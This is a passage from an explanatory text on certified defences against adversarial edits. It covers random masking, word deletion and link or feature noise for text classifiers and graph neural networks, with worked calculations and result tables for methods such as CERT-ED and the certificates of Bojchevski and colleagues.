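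Masking also helped in tests with real attacks. On AG News, it raised RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 15.8% to 55.1%. Part of this gain came from hiding information, because an attacker learns less from votes than from confidence scores. When the model averaged its scores instead of counting votes, accuracy under attack was 42.7%.

A later variant, *MaskPure* (2024), certified a median of at most two words on AG News. *RobustMask* (2025) extends random masking to models that rank texts, such as those that order search results.

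### Inserted and deleted words

A certificate against word replacements does not apply if the attacker inserts even one word. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by deleting random words instead of masking them. If an inserted word is deleted from a copy of the text, it leaves no gap.

If the method deletes each word with a probability of 90%, all of r changed words disappear from a copy with probability 0.9ʳ. For a two-class filter, a certificate against any r insertions, deletions or replacements requires the correct label to have a share of at least

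0.5 + (1 − 0.9ʳ)

Six edits require about 97% of the votes, and seven would require more than 100%. The table shows the results with RoBERTa as the underlying classifier. The last column is the median number of edits the method could certify.

| Dataset | Average length in words | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, smoothed | Certified edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, topics | 38 | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
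| IMDB, film reviews | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam-assassin, spam | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| LUN, unreliable news | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| SatNews, unreliable news | 385 | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

The median certificate of six edits for spam and LUN is the highest possible with 90% deletion. A certificate for eight edits, as on SatNews, requires a higher deletion rate. The classifier could evidently recognise unreliable news from a small fraction of its words, perhaps because the style is present throughout the article. Film reviews were harder, and Huang and colleagues suggest that single words such as "not" matter more in them.

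The guarantees take a lot of computation. For each text, Huang and colleagues classified 1,000 copies to make the prediction and 4,000 to calculate the certificate, which held with 95% confidence.

### Random changes to links

Networks need yet another kind of noise because they are sparse, meaning most pairs of nodes have no link. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020) point out in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* that flipping each pair in Cora-ML with just 1% probability would give each paper about 28 random new links. The average paper has about six links, so the random ones would far outnumber the real ones.

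They therefore used separate probabilities for deleting existing links and adding new ones. In one test they deleted 40% of the links but linked each pair of unlinked papers with a probability of only 0.002%, which adds about 0.06 links per paper. The method works with any GNN, including models that classify a whole network, such as the network of accounts that spread a news story.

The calculation is simplest when the noise only deletes links. Suppose a bot detector removes 80% of the links from each copy of the network and labels an account "bot" in 90% of the copies. If an attacker adds one link, it disappears from 80% of the copies, which are no different from copies of the original network. At least 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, of the votes must still be for "bot". The minimum is 58% after two added links and 46% after three, which is no longer a majority, so the detector can certify the account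 against two added links. If the vote were unanimous, it could certify the account against three at most.

A platform usually sees a network after an attacker has changed it, so it also needs to know whether added links could have caused the label it sees. If the detector would have called an account a bot before someone added ten links, at least 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰, or 5.4%, of the votes would still be for "bot" afterwards. A smaller share therefore proves that no set of ten added links caused the "human" label. This reverse check requires a guarantee against deletions, and Bojchevski and colleagues certified many more nodes against deletions when the noise only deleted links.

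They also certified changes to node features, which in Cora-ML record the words in each paper. The table shows the largest number of changes they could certify for a GCN, averaged over all nodes.

| Random noise | Deleted features | Added features |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of deletion or addition | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 60% chance of deletion, 1% of addition | 10.0 | 3.4 |
| 80% chance of deletion, 1% of addition | 12.7 | 4.9 |

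Certifying links was harder than certifying features, and added links were the hardest to certify against, because most nodes have few links and a few new ones can outweigh them. Bojchevski and colleagues concluded that none of the three GNN designs they tested was really robust, especially to changed links. Their certificates cover only evasion attacks, not poisoning.

The budget also excludes new accounts, since the certificate covers changes among a fixed set of nodes. In principle, a detector could randomly delete whole accounts from each copy of the network, just as CERT-ED deletes words. If each copy left out 90% of the accounts, the same calculation could certify a prediction against at most six new accounts, however many links each one had. To cover 200 new accounts, the number the attacker controlled in the RoBCtrl experiments, each copy would have to leave out more than 99.6% of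 the accounts. A more refined proof might improve on this by ignoring new accounts too far away to influence the target, but a coordinated group could place its accounts nearby.

### Small budgets and the wrong kind of change

An ordinary rephrasing can use up all the edits a certificate allows. TREPAT's rephrasing of the 11-word sentence about food prices, for example, takes five replacements and one deletion. Those six edits are as many as CERT-ED's median certificate allows for an entire LUN article of about 270 words. On IMDB, BERT-Attack changed an average of about nine words per review, compared with a median certificate of two. SAFER allows changes to every word, but it cannot cover a rephrasing that merges three words into two.

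Increasing the number of certified edits would not fully solve the problem, because some small edits change the correct label. A fact checker certified to keep its correct verdict on the claim about *Hannah and Her Sisters* after any single replacement must also accept the version with the wrong year. A toxicity filter certified against any one-word change to "Please ignore this idiot" must also flag "Please ignore this expert". Certificates restricted to synonyms largely avoid this problem if the table contains only true synonyms. Certificates against arbitrary edits better suit tasks such as detecting spam or unreliable sources, where a few words rarely determine the correct label.

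Within these limits, a valid certificate covers even attacks that nobody has invented, and it holds even if the attacker knows the whole model and can submit unlimited queries. Tests against existing attacks cannot guarantee this, so a defence such as SVD-GCN may seem strong only because nobody has yet found the right attack. A platform could use certificates to act automatically on certified predictions and send borderline cases to human moderators. However, a certified prediction can still be wrong, because the proof shows only that small changes would not alter it.
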